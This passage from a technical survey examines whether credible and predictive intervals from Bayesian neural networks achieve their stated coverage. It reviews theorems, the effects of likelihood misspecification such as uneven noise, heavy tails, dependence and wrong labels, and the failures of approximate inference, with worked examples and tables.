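| Wang and Ročková | The function's average over the observed inputs, and its average square | Deep ReLU network with most weights zero, and a prior to match; known Gaussian noise; smooth true function | None |
| Liu | The importance of each input, measured by the average squared slope | Truth inside the network class or very close to it; known Gaussian noise; width growing more slowly than √n; exact posterior | Subtract an estimate of the bias |
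| Franssen and Szabó | The whole function, within a ball | Bayesian last layer only; known smoothness and noise level; nearly optimal training; nearly orthogonal hidden units | Multiply the radius by a constant times log³ n |
| Bieringer and colleagues | The whole function, within a ball | One hidden layer, with a width that depends on the smoothness; bounded function; uniform prior on bounded weights | Compute the radius from the weights and multiply by log n |

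None of these theorems covers an interval for the function's value at one chosen input, such as the electricity network's interval at 35 degrees. Staying inside a ball limits a function's average error, but the function can still be far off at one temperature.

The average is a much easier target. In Wang and Ročková's proof, adding a small amount to the constant in the network's output layer shifts the average by the same amount and changes nothing else. The average therefore behaves almost like a single ordinary parameter, even though the function has infinitely many degrees of freedom. The true function need not be a network, and an extended version of the theorem does not require the user to know its smoothness. For averages that weight some inputs more than others, the proof needs a further condition that Wang and Ročková could not verify in general. For the average of the function's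 square, the number of derivatives the function has must be more than half its number of inputs. This condition is mild when the only input is a temperature, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so the function would need more than 1,536 derivatives.

Liu's theorem would let a user discard inputs whose importance interval includes zero. The correction for bias is necessary because an average of squares is always positive, so without it the interval for an irrelevant input would never contain the true value of zero. However, the limiting variance in the theorem is proportional to a quantity that is zero when the input has no effect. The limit for an irrelevant input is therefore a single point, which does not determine the interval's coverage, even though irrelevant inputs are the most important case when deciding what to discard. The simulations used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo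 on networks with 50 hidden units per layer and at most 2,000 observations. They compared the spread and shape of the posterior with the theorem's limit, but did not measure how often the intervals contained the true value.

Liu considers the limit on width realistic because successful image networks have around a thousand nodes in their output layer, and ImageNet has 14 million images, whose square root is about 3,700. But the ImageNet challenge's training set has only 1.28 million images, whose square root is about 1,130, and ResNet-50's last hidden layer is wider than that, with 2,048 units. In any case, the condition describes how width grows as the sample grows, so a single trained network can't satisfy or violate it.

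Franssen and Szabó did count. Their method splits the data in half. Ordinary training on one half produces a network, whose last layer they remove. The outputs of the remaining hidden units serve as fixed building blocks, and the other half of the data gives a posterior over the weights that combine them. In the simulations they trained ordinary dense networks by gradient descent and did not enforce the theorem's conditions on sparsity or orthogonality. They tried two true functions of one input and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. For the harder function, the credible balls contained the truth in these shares of the runs:

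| Radius multiplied by | n = 1,000 | n = 5,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (ordinary credible ball) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| √log n | 83.4% | 69.3% | 73.6% | 0.3% |
| log n | 93.4% | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary ball also missed the other function every time, and more data did not help. At n = 50,000 the posterior mean was on average 75.7 from the truth, in the paper's units, while the ball's radius was 19.7. Both had shrunk since n = 1,000, but the radius had shrunk faster. Multiplying the radius by log n, which is 10.8 at that size, makes it almost three times the average error. The larger ball is safe, but it no longer corresponds to 95% or any other stated level. The factor in the theorem is log³ n, about 1,270, times an unspecified constant.

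Part of the problem is that the posterior treats the hidden units as fixed. Franssen and Szabó illustrate this with an extreme case, in which they insert a layer with a single unit just before the output of a trained network whose output is never negative. The function stays the same, but the last layer now has only one weight. Its posterior is extremely narrow because the calculation no longer includes any uncertainty about the function's shape. The condition that hidden units be nearly orthogonal rules this case out. Some enlargement may be unavoidable even without a network. *Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016) proves that it is necessary in regression with a broad family of priors that first draw the number of terms and then their coefficients.

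The theory is more manageable when separate data train the hidden units and the last layer, but in practice the same data often train both. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) studies networks trained this way, with a variational approximation for the Bayesian output layer. It points out that the classical theorem assumes a model specified in advance and an exact posterior, and these networks have neither.

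Bieringer and colleagues treat all the weights of a network with one hidden layer as uncertain. They call coverage guarantees for Bayesian neural networks a "longstanding open problem", because very different weights can give the same function. They therefore measure the credible ball's radius in weight space, as the distance from a fixed point that captures 95% of the posterior, and convert it into a distance between functions. This makes the ball very large, because reordering the hidden units produces equally probable copies of every setting, scattered through weight space, and a region with 95% of the posterior must reach nearly all of them. They prove that the ordinary credible ball shrinks at nearly the best possible rate and that the enlarged ball covers the truth, but they do not prove both properties for the same ball.

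The posterior in that theorem is also flatter than Bayes' rule would make it, because the theorem limits how much weight the data receive. If the function stays between −1 and 1, the paper's explicit limit amounts to assuming noise with a standard deviation of at least 9.8, whatever the real noise level. The authors do not expect a coverage result for a version that chooses the network's width from the data without conditions like polished tails, which they say "seem infeasible" for network weights.

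Networks in use are dense and have many outputs. Their users choose the width by trial and error, do not know the noise level or how smooth the true function is, and stop training without knowing how close they are to the best fit. Coulson and Wells (2026), in *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, write that many theoretical studies rest on "highly technical and unrealistic assumptions", and single out the requirement that width or depth grow with the sample size. Their own results hold for networks of any fixed size, but they concern the average error of estimates, not coverage. The existing theorems are therefore evidence that good coverage is possible in principle for some summaries, but users cannot rely on them to judge the intervals from a particular trained network.

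### When the network grows with the data

Developers often enlarge a network when they obtain more data. Fisher and Marzouk asked whether the posterior predictive distribution still narrows in that case. They studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, d inputs, p hidden units and n observations. To avoid doubts about sampling, they restricted the inner weights to a finite list of candidates and kept a Gaussian prior on the output weights. For each candidate the problem reduces to linear regression, which has an exact solution. The forecast is then an exact weighted average of Gaussians:

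p(y′ | x′, D) = Σⱼ P(candidate j | D) × N(y′; mⱼ, sⱼ²)

The weight of a candidate is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the observed outputs.

The main experiment used 200,000 candidates drawn from a Gaussian distribution, all with equal prior probability. The data narrowed the forecast in every case shown. With 10 inputs, up to 98% of the candidates kept a noticeable weight. With 100 or 1,000 inputs and about as many hidden units as observations, often only one did, and the forecast became a single narrow peak. This peak may be a result of the small sample rather than of learning. As n grew, the candidates differed more in how well they fitted the data, so one could dominate simply because the sample contained no other candidate that fitted equally well.

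Fisher and Marzouk therefore worked out which hidden-unit outputs would make the observed data nearly as probable as possible, and built 1,000 competing sets of inner weights that produce those outputs. All of these sets fit the training data equally well but give different predictions at new inputs, and the differences do not come from reordering or rescaling units. With these sets, the variance of the predictive distribution grew as n, p and d increased in proportion.

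Part of the reason is that growth "in proportion" makes the network larger relative to its data. The network has p(d + 1) weights, so with as many hidden units as observations there are 11 weights per observation when d is 10, and 1,001 when d is 1,000. The experiment does not cover the case where an engineer collects more readings for a network of fixed size. The construction also needs at least as many inputs as observations to guarantee a solution. It uses the observed outputs to choose the candidate weight settings, so the distribution over weights is not a prior in the usual sense. A continuous prior might give these candidates little probability compared with other settings.

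A forecast that stays wide may still contain the truth 95% of the time, or more often. But the result rules out justifying that coverage with the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which the data eventually single out one function and the prior stops mattering. Fisher and Marzouk interpret the remaining width as the lasting influence of the prior. If they are right, then even as the data set and the network grow together, the coverage of the exact posterior still depends on a prior over weights that few users can defend.

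## Checking the likelihood

More data reduces the influence of the prior but not that of the likelihood. If the likelihood is wrong, an interval can still have the wrong width when more data has centered it on the right value, or it can shrink around a wrong value.

### The theorem for a wrong model

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved a version of the theorem for models in which no setting of the weights generated the data. The true setting w₀ gives way to w\*, the setting whose predictions come closest to the real process. Closeness here means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average over real data of

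log [ true density of y / p(y | x, w) ]

As n grows, the posterior and the maximum likelihood estimate ŵ both concentrate on w\*, but with different spreads:

posterior: p(w | D) ≈ N(ŵ, V⁻¹/n)

estimate across data sets: ŵ ≈ N(w\*, V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n)

The two matrices are

V = −E[∇² log p(y | x, w\*)]

J = E[∇ log p(y | x, w\*) ∇ log p(y | x, w\*)ᵀ]

where E averages over the real process. V is the curvature of the average log likelihood at its peak. J is the variability of its slope from one observation to the next. Statisticians call V⁻¹JV⁻¹ the sandwich covariance, because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹. If the likelihood is correct, V and J both equal the Fisher information and the two spreads agree. If it is wrong, they generally differ, however much data there is.

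For a regression network that contains the true curve, the formulas become

V = E[∇f ∇fᵀ] / σ²

J = E[s(x)² ∇f ∇fᵀ] / σ⁴

where s(x) is the real standard deviation of the noise at input x. The posterior's width depends on the assumed σ, while the real spread of the estimate depends on how noisy the readings are at each input.

The theorem requires a single closest setting and an invertible V, so redundant hidden units cause the same trouble as they do in a correct model. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, point out that w\* in general has no real-life interpretation, though some features of it may. In Gaussian regression, f(x, w\*) is the curve with the smallest average squared distance from the true one, so it equals the true curve if the network can produce it. Wu and Martin note that even then, coverage can be arbitrarily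 far from the stated level. A variational approximation takes less computation but does not avoid the problem, since Wang and Blei, in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, proved that the variational posterior centres on the same closest setting.

### Two examples with the wrong noise

Suppose an engineer estimates a constant θ from n readings, using a flat prior and assuming a noise standard deviation of 1 when it is actually 2. The slope of the log likelihood for one reading is y − θ, so V = 1 and J = 4. The posterior standard deviation is 1/√n, but the sample mean's actual standard deviation is 2/√n. The 95% interval extends 1.96/√n to each side, which is only 0.98 actual standard deviations, so it contains θ in about 67% of data sets for any n. If the engineer had assumed 2 and the actual value were 1, coverage would have been 99.99%. Kleijn and van der Vaart use the same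 model to show that coverage can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 100%.

The interval for a new reading also has 67% coverage here, so the error would show up quickly in a check on held-out data. Estimating σ from the data would remove the error.

Fitting a single σ is not enough to get the stated coverage across inputs if the noise is uneven. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 for half the inputs and 3 for the other half. The model fits a separate mean for each half but one σ for both. With plenty of data, the fitted variance approaches (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so σ is about 2.24 and a 95% predictive interval extends 4.38 to each side of the mean. That is 4.38 noise standard deviations in the quiet half and 1.46 in the noisy half, so the interval is too wide for the first and too narrow for the second.

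| | Quiet half | Noisy half | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage of 95% predictive intervals | nearly 100% | 86% | 93% |
| Coverage of 95% credible intervals for the mean | nearly 100% | 86% | 95%, for the average of the two means |
| Mean squared error divided by σ² | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The posterior variance is 10/n for each of the two means, but the sandwich formula gives 2/n for the quiet half and 18/n for the noisy one. For the average of the two means, both calculations give 5/n, so its interval is right even though the intervals for the individual means are wrong. Checking only the overall mean squared error would not reveal the problem, because it equals the value the model implies.

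### Whether a more flexible network removes the problem

Enough hidden units, in line with Neal's case for large networks, should remove misspecification in the curve, or mean function, but not in the noise model, which is a separate assumption. In the example above, the model already had both means right, so more hidden units would not have fixed its noise model.

Flexibility can even make matters worse. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) built a regression problem in which every candidate model contained the true curve and was wrong only in assuming a constant σ. In the simplest version, a coin toss decides each observation. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1 and y is Gaussian noise around zero. On tails, x and y are both exactly zero. The true curve is therefore flat, and about half the observations lie exactly on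 it.

They fitted polynomials of degree up to 50, with substantial prior probability on the flat line. After 100 observations, the posterior average still wiggled badly. Fitting only the noisy readings, for which the constant σ is correct, gave good predictions, so including the fifty perfect readings caused the bad fit.

This happens because the posterior averages many wiggly polynomials that pass close to zero at x = 0 and disagree elsewhere. Their average forecast is narrow at x = 0 and wider away from it, like the real noise. No single curve can match that pattern, because each has the same σ at every x. The average can therefore assign higher probability to the data than the best single curve does, even though almost every curve in it is poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. In one run of their main experiment, after about 90 observations, the average's log probability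 was more than 30 units higher than that of the best single parameter setting. If the model and prior were correct, the chance of such a lead over a setting drawn from the prior would be less than one in ten trillion.

The main experiment used up to 50 input variables, of which four mattered. The intervals were badly placed, and they were also overconfident, since actual squared errors were larger than the posterior implied. Ordinary Bayesian inference recovered only at very large sample sizes, and raising the limit to 100 variables delayed recovery further. When the noise was evenly spread, the extra variables did no harm. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that the posterior would never recover with unlimited variables, which they call inconsistency. They support this with experiments but do not prove it.

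Noiseless readings are an extreme case, but the same effects appeared on a smaller scale when the easy readings had a little noise. Grünwald and van Ommen also cite a thesis in which de Heide found that ordinary Bayesian regression overfit daily temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London. Both datasets appear to have uneven noise.

Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reanalysed the example and attributed much of the problem to the prior. She calculates that at 100 observations the prior settings pull the posterior away from the closest setting, and that weaker priors would largely prevent this. Most of her conditions compare a prior setting or the number of variables with n, so they concern how many observations the posterior needs to recover. Grünwald and van Ommen had already tried other priors. One worked well when 50% of the readings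 were easy but failed when that share rose slightly, and fixing σ well above its best value also helped. The prior clearly matters, but choosing a weak one does not reliably fix the problem. Grünwald and van Ommen's own remedy gives the likelihood less weight than Bayes' rule does.

Zhang and Nalisnick (2021), in *On the Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Neural Networks*, extended the result to Bayesian neural networks. In their experiments, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was inconsistent and variational inference was not, even though Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approximates the posterior more closely. This may be because a variational approximation usually covers only the region around one setting of the weights, so it cannot represent the scattered curves that hypercompression requires. Variational intervals would still have the wrong width, because a constant σ makes them too wide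 for inputs with little noise and too narrow for inputs with a lot.

A better answer is to give the network a second output for the standard deviation of the noise at each input. This can remove the error in the two-halves example, though the model still assumes that the noise is Gaussian and the readings are independent. But if the curve passes exactly through a reading, the likelihood grows without limit as the standard deviation at that input falls to zero. Only the prior, or a limit on the network, then prevents intervals of almost no width.

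### Heavy tails and the choice of Student's t

Real errors often include more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution would produce. Student's t distribution has heavier tails. A number called the degrees of freedom controls how heavy they are, and the distribution approaches a Gaussian as that number grows.

The effect of a wrong noise distribution on an interval's coverage depends heavily on the interval's nominal level. If the real noise follows a t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the model uses a Gaussian with the correct variance, 95% predictive intervals still contain almost 95% of new readings. The 99% intervals miss about twice as often as stated, and the 99.9% intervals about eight times as often. The Gaussian is therefore usually acceptable for 95% intervals, but not for a safety limit set at one in a thousand.

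Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Likelihood Distributions*, compared Gaussian, skewed and t likelihoods in networks trained by variational inference. Their real data were 9,568 records from a power plant and a series of German electricity demand. They trained nine network shapes on each dataset, using 30 random seeds per configuration. They scored forecasts by the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the distance between the whole predicted distribution and the outcome, so lower is better. The t likelihood, with five degrees of freedom, scored significantly better in 17 of the 18 combinations of dataset and network shape, and the other showed no clear difference. On mean squared error, the t likelihood was better in 11 combinations and the Gaussian in three, with no clear difference in the remaining four.

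Matching the likelihood to the real noise mattered less than one might expect. In a set of simulations with y = x³ plus noise, they tried three kinds of noise and four network shapes. The table counts which likelihood had the significantly better probability score:

| Observations | Student's t best | Gaussian best | No clear winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
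| 3,000 | 10 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| 30,000 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The t likelihood performed better in three of four comparisons with 3,000 observations, even when the noise was Gaussian, but in none with 300, even when the noise was t-distributed.

These results support the t likelihood as a default for forecasting but provide little evidence about coverage. Hsia and colleagues report that calibration plots looked much the same for all the likelihoods and that the t intervals were narrower in a sample forecast, but they give no coverage rates. The choice of shape alone would not change a 95% interval much, because they gave the t distribution the same variance as the Gaussian. Its 95% interval extends 1.99 standard deviations to each side instead of 1.96, so any larger difference in width must come from how training changed the networks. Their set-up is also unusual because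 it takes the likelihood's standard deviation from the spread of the sampled networks' outputs, whereas the usual regression model has a separate σ.

A heavy-tailed likelihood can also hide uneven noise. The pooled residuals from the quiet and noisy halves have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so a user who looked only at their overall distribution might well switch to a Student's t likelihood. If this widened the intervals until they covered exactly 95% of all readings, they would still cover only 90% of the noisy half.

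### Wrong labels and dependent readings

In classification, the usual likelihood is the probability that the network assigns to the recorded label, with no allowance for labelling mistakes. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", and the network assigns "dog" a probability of one in a million. That photograph lowers the log likelihood by 13.8. If the likelihood allowed for 5% of labels being wrong, spread evenly over the nine incorrect classes out of ten, the photograph could lower it by at most 5.2. The usual likelihood therefore pushes the weights much harder towards reproducing the mistake.

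A flexible network may be able to reproduce a wrong label while also fitting the other photographs. Gelada and Buckman, in a blog post critical of Bayesian neural networks, argue that Bayesian inference cannot give useful uncertainties if the prior does not distinguish functions that generalise from those that don't. A function that has memorised wrong labels clearly does not generalise, but a likelihood that doesn't allow for labelling errors favours it.

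Multiplying the observations' densities to get the likelihood also requires their noise to be independent. The noise in hourly electricity readings rarely is, because an unusually busy afternoon raises several readings in a row. Suppose the noise in consecutive hours has a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation decays geometrically over longer gaps. The average of a long series then has nine times the variance that it would have under independence. A 95% credible interval for the mean that assumes independence is therefore a third as wide as it should be and covers the true mean about 49% of the time.

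This hardly shows in the coverage of predictive intervals. With a long training series, most of their width comes from noise in the new reading, so they still contain about 95% of later readings. However, the misses come in runs. After one miss, the next hour's reading also falls outside its interval more than 40% of the time. An operator who holds reserve power for an isolated bad hour would need to plan for several in a row.

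Forecasting systems often create additional dependence between training examples. Hsia and colleagues' demand model uses eight days of hourly data to predict the next two. If such windows start every hour, a single reading can appear as an output in 48 training examples, so it enters the likelihood as 48 observations. Developers create a similar problem when they add altered copies of the same photograph to a training set.

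### Systematic error in the curve

A model can also be too simple for the curve, or lack inputs needed to determine the output. If we fit a straight line with Gaussian noise to noiseless data from y = x², with x uniform between −1 and 1, the closest line is flat at 1/3 and the fitted σ approaches 0.298 as the sample grows. This σ comes entirely from the line's misfit.

With 1,000 observations, the 95% credible interval for the line at x = 0 runs from about 0.315 to 0.352, although the true value is 0. More data would narrow the interval around 1/3. The predictive interval, from −0.25 to 0.92, contains about 96% of new observations, so its marginal coverage is close to the stated level. But it misses every observation with x beyond ±0.958 and no others, whereas under the likelihood, misses are equally likely at every x.

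Chemists meet this problem with interatomic potentials, fast models that predict energies and forces from the positions of atoms. They often train these models on quantum-mechanical calculations, which have very little noise. Thaler, Doehner and Zavadlav (2022), in *Scalable Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Network Potentials*, used a Gaussian likelihood with a single noise level learned from the data. In a test on 100 noiseless values of a simple known potential, the Bayesian methods estimated the noise at about 0.001, in units of the potential's depth, but their root-mean-square errors on held-out points within the training range were 0.011 to 0.023. An interval built from the noise term alone would have been far too narrow, so the uncertainty about the weights had to account for nearly all the error.

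Thaler and colleagues then simulated liquid water and a small molecule, alanine dipeptide, with models that merge groups of atoms into single particles. Different arrangements of the atoms can then give the network the same input, which creates real noise. They report that stochastic-gradient sampling and deep ensembles both reliably captured this noise and the uncertainty from limited data. Neither captured systematic error, which the modeller has to reduce by building a better model before the intervals can be accurate.

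In smaller potentials, systematic error can be the largest part of the uncertainty. Swinburne (2024), in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, considers models with far more observations than parameters, where the Bayesian parameter uncertainty vanishes as data accumulate but the misfit remains, as with the straight line. Perez (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, argues that misspecification is now a larger source of uncertainty than lack of data in many practical settings, including a large class of machine-learned potentials. A regression method that keeps the parameters uncertain in proportion to the misfit produced ranges that enclosed the errors for a broad set of tungsten properties outside the training data.

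The argument for flexible networks is strongest here, since a larger network can reduce the misfit itself. But it may no longer have many observations per weight. *Physics Informed Priors for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a large potential called MACE for which the data are scarce relative to the whole network. The method for misspecified models suits only MACE's final linear layer, where observations far outnumber parameters, so the calculation leaves out uncertainty in the earlier layers.

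### What residuals can show

A residual is the difference between a reading and the network's prediction. Residuals from the training data are usually too small, because the weights were fitted to that data. In a linear model with ten free weights and thirty readings, the average squared residual is two thirds of the noise variance, and a large network may reduce the residuals to zero. The checks below therefore need readings that were not used in training.

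| Error in the likelihood | Check | What the check can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uneven noise | Compare the spread of residuals across ranges of each input | Small differences, or noise that varies with something nobody recorded |
| Heavy tails | Plot sorted residuals, divided by their predicted standard deviations, against Gaussian quantiles | Extremes rarer than the sample can contain |
| Dependence | Correlate residuals with earlier ones, and within each building or patient | Any form of dependence other than those tested |
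| Wrong curve | Average the residuals within ranges of each input | Errors at inputs without readings |
| Wrong labels | Have experts relabel a random sample | Mistakes that the experts share |

These checks detect large errors more reliably than small ones. With fifteen held-out readings from each half of the earlier example, a standard 5% test for a difference in variance would detect the difference between noise levels of 1 and 3 in about 98% of data sets, but between levels of 1 and 1.3 in only about 15%. The coverage error would also be smaller at 1 and 1.3, with 95% predictive intervals covering 98% of the quiet half and 92% of the noisy half, but it could still matter to someone who works only with noisy cases.

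Grünwald and van Ommen summarize overconfidence as the actual mean squared error divided by the value that the posterior predictive distribution implies. A ratio above 1 means that the intervals are too narrow on average. The ratio is 4 in the first noise example. It is 1 overall in the second, so the user also has to calculate it within groups. A warning sign of hypercompression is an averaged forecast that scores far better than the individual sampled networks. Some gap is normal while the networks still disagree for lack of data, but a large gap that persists as readings accumulate is a reason to suspect the noise model.

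In a small model, an engineer can also estimate the matrices V and J and compare them. A clear difference shows that the likelihood is wrong. For a network the size of ResNet-50, the matrices are too large to estimate and compare, so the engineer would have to choose a few important outputs and check their residuals.

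## Checking whether the posterior was computed

Even when data are plentiful and the likelihood is correct, an interval's coverage depends on the program that computes it. Most of the coverage results so far concern the exact posterior, but nearly every Bayesian neural network in use has an approximate one. A theorem about the exact posterior applies to the approximation only if someone also proves that the two have almost the same position and width.

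A straight line is enough to show why. Suppose the engineer fits y = c + ux to n readings, with a flat prior and a known noise level σ. The temperatures average 20 degrees, with a standard deviation of 5. The exact posterior variance of the line's height at temperature x is

exact: (σ²/n) × (1 + (x − 20)²/25)

All the readings lie far from 0 degrees, so a steeper line needs a lower intercept to pass through them. This gives c and u a posterior correlation of −0.97. Mean-field variational inference, the common version with an independent Gaussian for every weight, cannot represent any correlation. It finds the right values for c and u on average, but its variance for the line's height is

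mean-field: (σ²/n) × (1 + x²/425)

| Temperature | Mean-field width divided by exact width | Coverage of the mean-field 95% credible interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 degrees | 0.24 | 37% |
| 20 degrees | 1.39 | 99.4% |
| 35 degrees | 0.62 | 78% |

Both variances shrink in proportion to 1/n, so these coverage rates are the same for any number of readings. The engineer could subtract 20 from every temperature, which would remove the correlation and make the approximation exact. No equally simple change of variables would do this for a network's weights.

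### Uncertainty between clusters of data

In a network, independent weights can also make it impossible for the interval to widen where data are missing. Foong, Burt and colleagues, in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), proved this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Take two inputs p and q on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it, and a point r between them that is closer to the origin than either. Whatever independent Gaussians the weights have,

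variance of f(r) ≤ variance of f(p) + variance of f(q)

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both p and q, it cannot exceed 0.14 at r, even if there are no readings near r. The limit is stricter for Monte Carlo dropout that switches off hidden units but not inputs. The variance at any point between p and q then cannot exceed the larger of the variances at p and q, so the standard deviation stays at or below 0.1. These limits hold for every distribution in the family, so a better optimiser or a different prior cannot remove them. They also apply to a Laplace approximation that ignores correlations.

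The proof starts from the formula for the network, f(x) = b + Σ wᵢ max(0, aᵢ(x)), where each aᵢ is a linear function of the input. If the first-layer weights are fixed and the output weights are independent, the variances add:

variance of f(x) = Var(b) + Σ Var(wᵢ) max(0, aᵢ(x))²

Each term in the sum is zero on one side of a boundary and rises as a parabola on the other. Adding such curves can produce a valley but never a hump between two low points. This completes the proof for this kind of dropout, because it leaves the first-layer weights fixed. In the mean-field case those weights vary too, which adds a second component to the variance, and Foong and colleagues derive the weaker bound for this case separately. Correlated output weights would add covariance terms, which can be negative and so allow a hump.

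The limit matters only if the exact posterior has a hump. The exact variance of the straight line, for instance, has its minimum at 20 degrees and no hump. To check whether a network's exact posterior has one, Foong and colleagues fitted a network with 50 hidden units to two separate clusters of points. As references they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that the network approaches as its hidden layer widens and for which exact formulas exist. The two references gave almost indistinguishable results, and both were much more uncertain in the gap than at the clusters. Mean-field inference and dropout were about as confident in the gap as at the data.

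With two or more hidden layers, a network with independent Gaussian weights can approximate both any continuous mean curve and any continuous variance curve at once, as closely as desired. A network with dropout can too. In the Gaussian construction, one unit in the second hidden layer supplies the mean through an output weight with almost no variance. Another unit supplies the standard deviation through an output weight with mean 0 and variance 1.

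Training may not find such a solution. Foong and colleagues compared the standard deviations of networks with one to ten hidden layers against those of the Gaussian process at 300 points along the line joining the clusters. Mean-field inference and dropout were often overconfident by a factor of ten in the gap between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at the clusters, and adding layers did not help. When they started the optimisation from weights that already gave a suitably larger standard deviation in the gap, training removed the increase. The objective that variational inference optimises is therefore at least part of the cause.

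These tests used small data sets with few inputs. Foong and colleagues acknowledge that Farquhar and co-authors viewed mean-field inference in deep networks more favourably, based on image classification scores and distances between distributions over weights. Both findings can be right, because neither measure captures how wide the forecasts are in a gap in the data.

Errors of this kind can also ruin active learning, because they vary between inputs and so change which points have the widest intervals. Foong and colleagues started with five labelled points from a data set of 11,934 ship propulsion records, then added fifty more, each time choosing the most uncertain remaining point. They scaled the outputs so that always predicting zero gives an error of about 1.

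| Method | Error after choosing points by uncertainty | Error after choosing points at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian process, one hidden layer | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field, one hidden layer | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Dropout, one hidden layer | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Mean-field, four hidden layers | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout, four hidden layers | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The mean-field network with one hidden layer took no points at all from many clusters, including all those nearest the origin.

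### Why test scores can favour a poor approximation

Developers often support an approximation by reporting its test log-likelihood, the average log probability that its forecast gives to held-out outputs. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, show why this is weak evidence. They generated data from the curve y = 0.1x³ plus noise, with no training points between −1 and 1, and treated a long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the exact posterior. Probabilistic backpropagation, a fast approximation, gave the same average curve but a far narrower forecast, yet its test log-likelihood was −0.25, better than the −0.42 from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

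The exact posterior is wide in the gap because the model allows many curves there. The true cubic happens to be nearly flat between −1 and 1, so the average curve was close to it and the extra width only lowered the score. For a Gaussian forecast centred on the right value, a standard deviation twice the real one lowers the expected score by 0.32. The approximation gave better forecasts for this curve, but its narrow forecast would miss a bump in the gap, and the training data cannot rule one out.

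Yao and colleagues designed a second data set whose variation matched what the prior allows, so that good scores would be more informative. They ran ten approximations on it with the true noise level. The table gives seven methods, including the reference, and the share of observations inside their 95% intervals:

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (reference) | 86% | 1.79 |
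| Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86% | 2.62 |
| Deep ensemble | 84% | 1.50 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 75% | 1.37 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 60% | 1.64 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 46% | 1.67 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 32% | 0.81 |

Three more elaborate variational methods, designed to capture dependence between weights, covered only 63% to 65%.

Coverage separates the worst methods from the rest, but it cannot identify the exact posterior. The stochastic-gradient version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo matched the reference's coverage with intervals 46% wider. Mean-field intervals were almost as wide as the reference's on average but covered about half as many observations, partly because their centres were further from the truth. The reference covered less than 95% of observations, which is consistent with the theory because this was one data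 set and the theory guarantees 95% only on average over the prior.

### A near-exact posterior for an image classifier

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) made the main attempt to compute a near-exact posterior for networks of practical size, in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 of Google's tensor processing units, chips built for training neural networks. Their main network was a 20-layer image classifier, and their data were 40,960 training photographs from CIFAR-10. They used no altered copies of the photographs, to keep the posterior well defined, and replaced ReLU with a smoother function, to keep the posterior smooth.

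Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains, which are sampling runs from different random starting weights. Each chain took 290 steps, and they discarded the first 50 as warm-up, which left 720 samples across the three. Each step required 70,248 gradients, each computed on the whole training set. The whole run took as much computation as 60 million epochs, or passes through the data, of ordinary training. They intended it as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, not as a practical method.

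To check convergence, they used R-hat, which compares the variance of a quantity over all chains pooled with its average variance within a single chain. A value near 1 means each chain varies about as much as all of them together, and a large value means the chains have stayed in different regions. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images, and for 98% of those from a second network, which classified film reviews. It was also small for most individual weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling from different distributions over the weights.

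Izmailov and colleagues trust R-hat more for the predictions than for the weights, because people use a network for its predictions. A network's symmetries are another reason to check the predictions. If two chains for the electricity network settled on opposite signs for one unit's weights, R-hat for those weights would be very large, even though both chains would give the same curve.

In a blog post, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Lucius Bushnaq objects that the posterior is a distribution over weights, so the chains have to mix in weight space. Some functions correspond to far larger regions of weight space than others. A correct sampler spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability, but chains could all spend too much time in small regions and still agree on their predictions. Bushnaq suspects that this happened, and that these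 small regions contain the solutions that generalise badly.

He started from the mistaken premise that the sampled networks generalised worse than ordinarily trained ones, which he considered implausible for a correct posterior. On unaltered test images, the sampled posterior classified 89.6% correctly, compared with 83.4% for a single trained network and 88.5% for an ensemble of 50. It did worse than the ensemble only on corrupted images. But his argument about mixing does not depend on that premise. Large R-hat values for weights can result from symmetry or from a region that some chains never reached, and R-hat doesn't distinguish the two. Izmailov and colleagues themselves write that regions holding most of the posterior probability could remain undiscovered.

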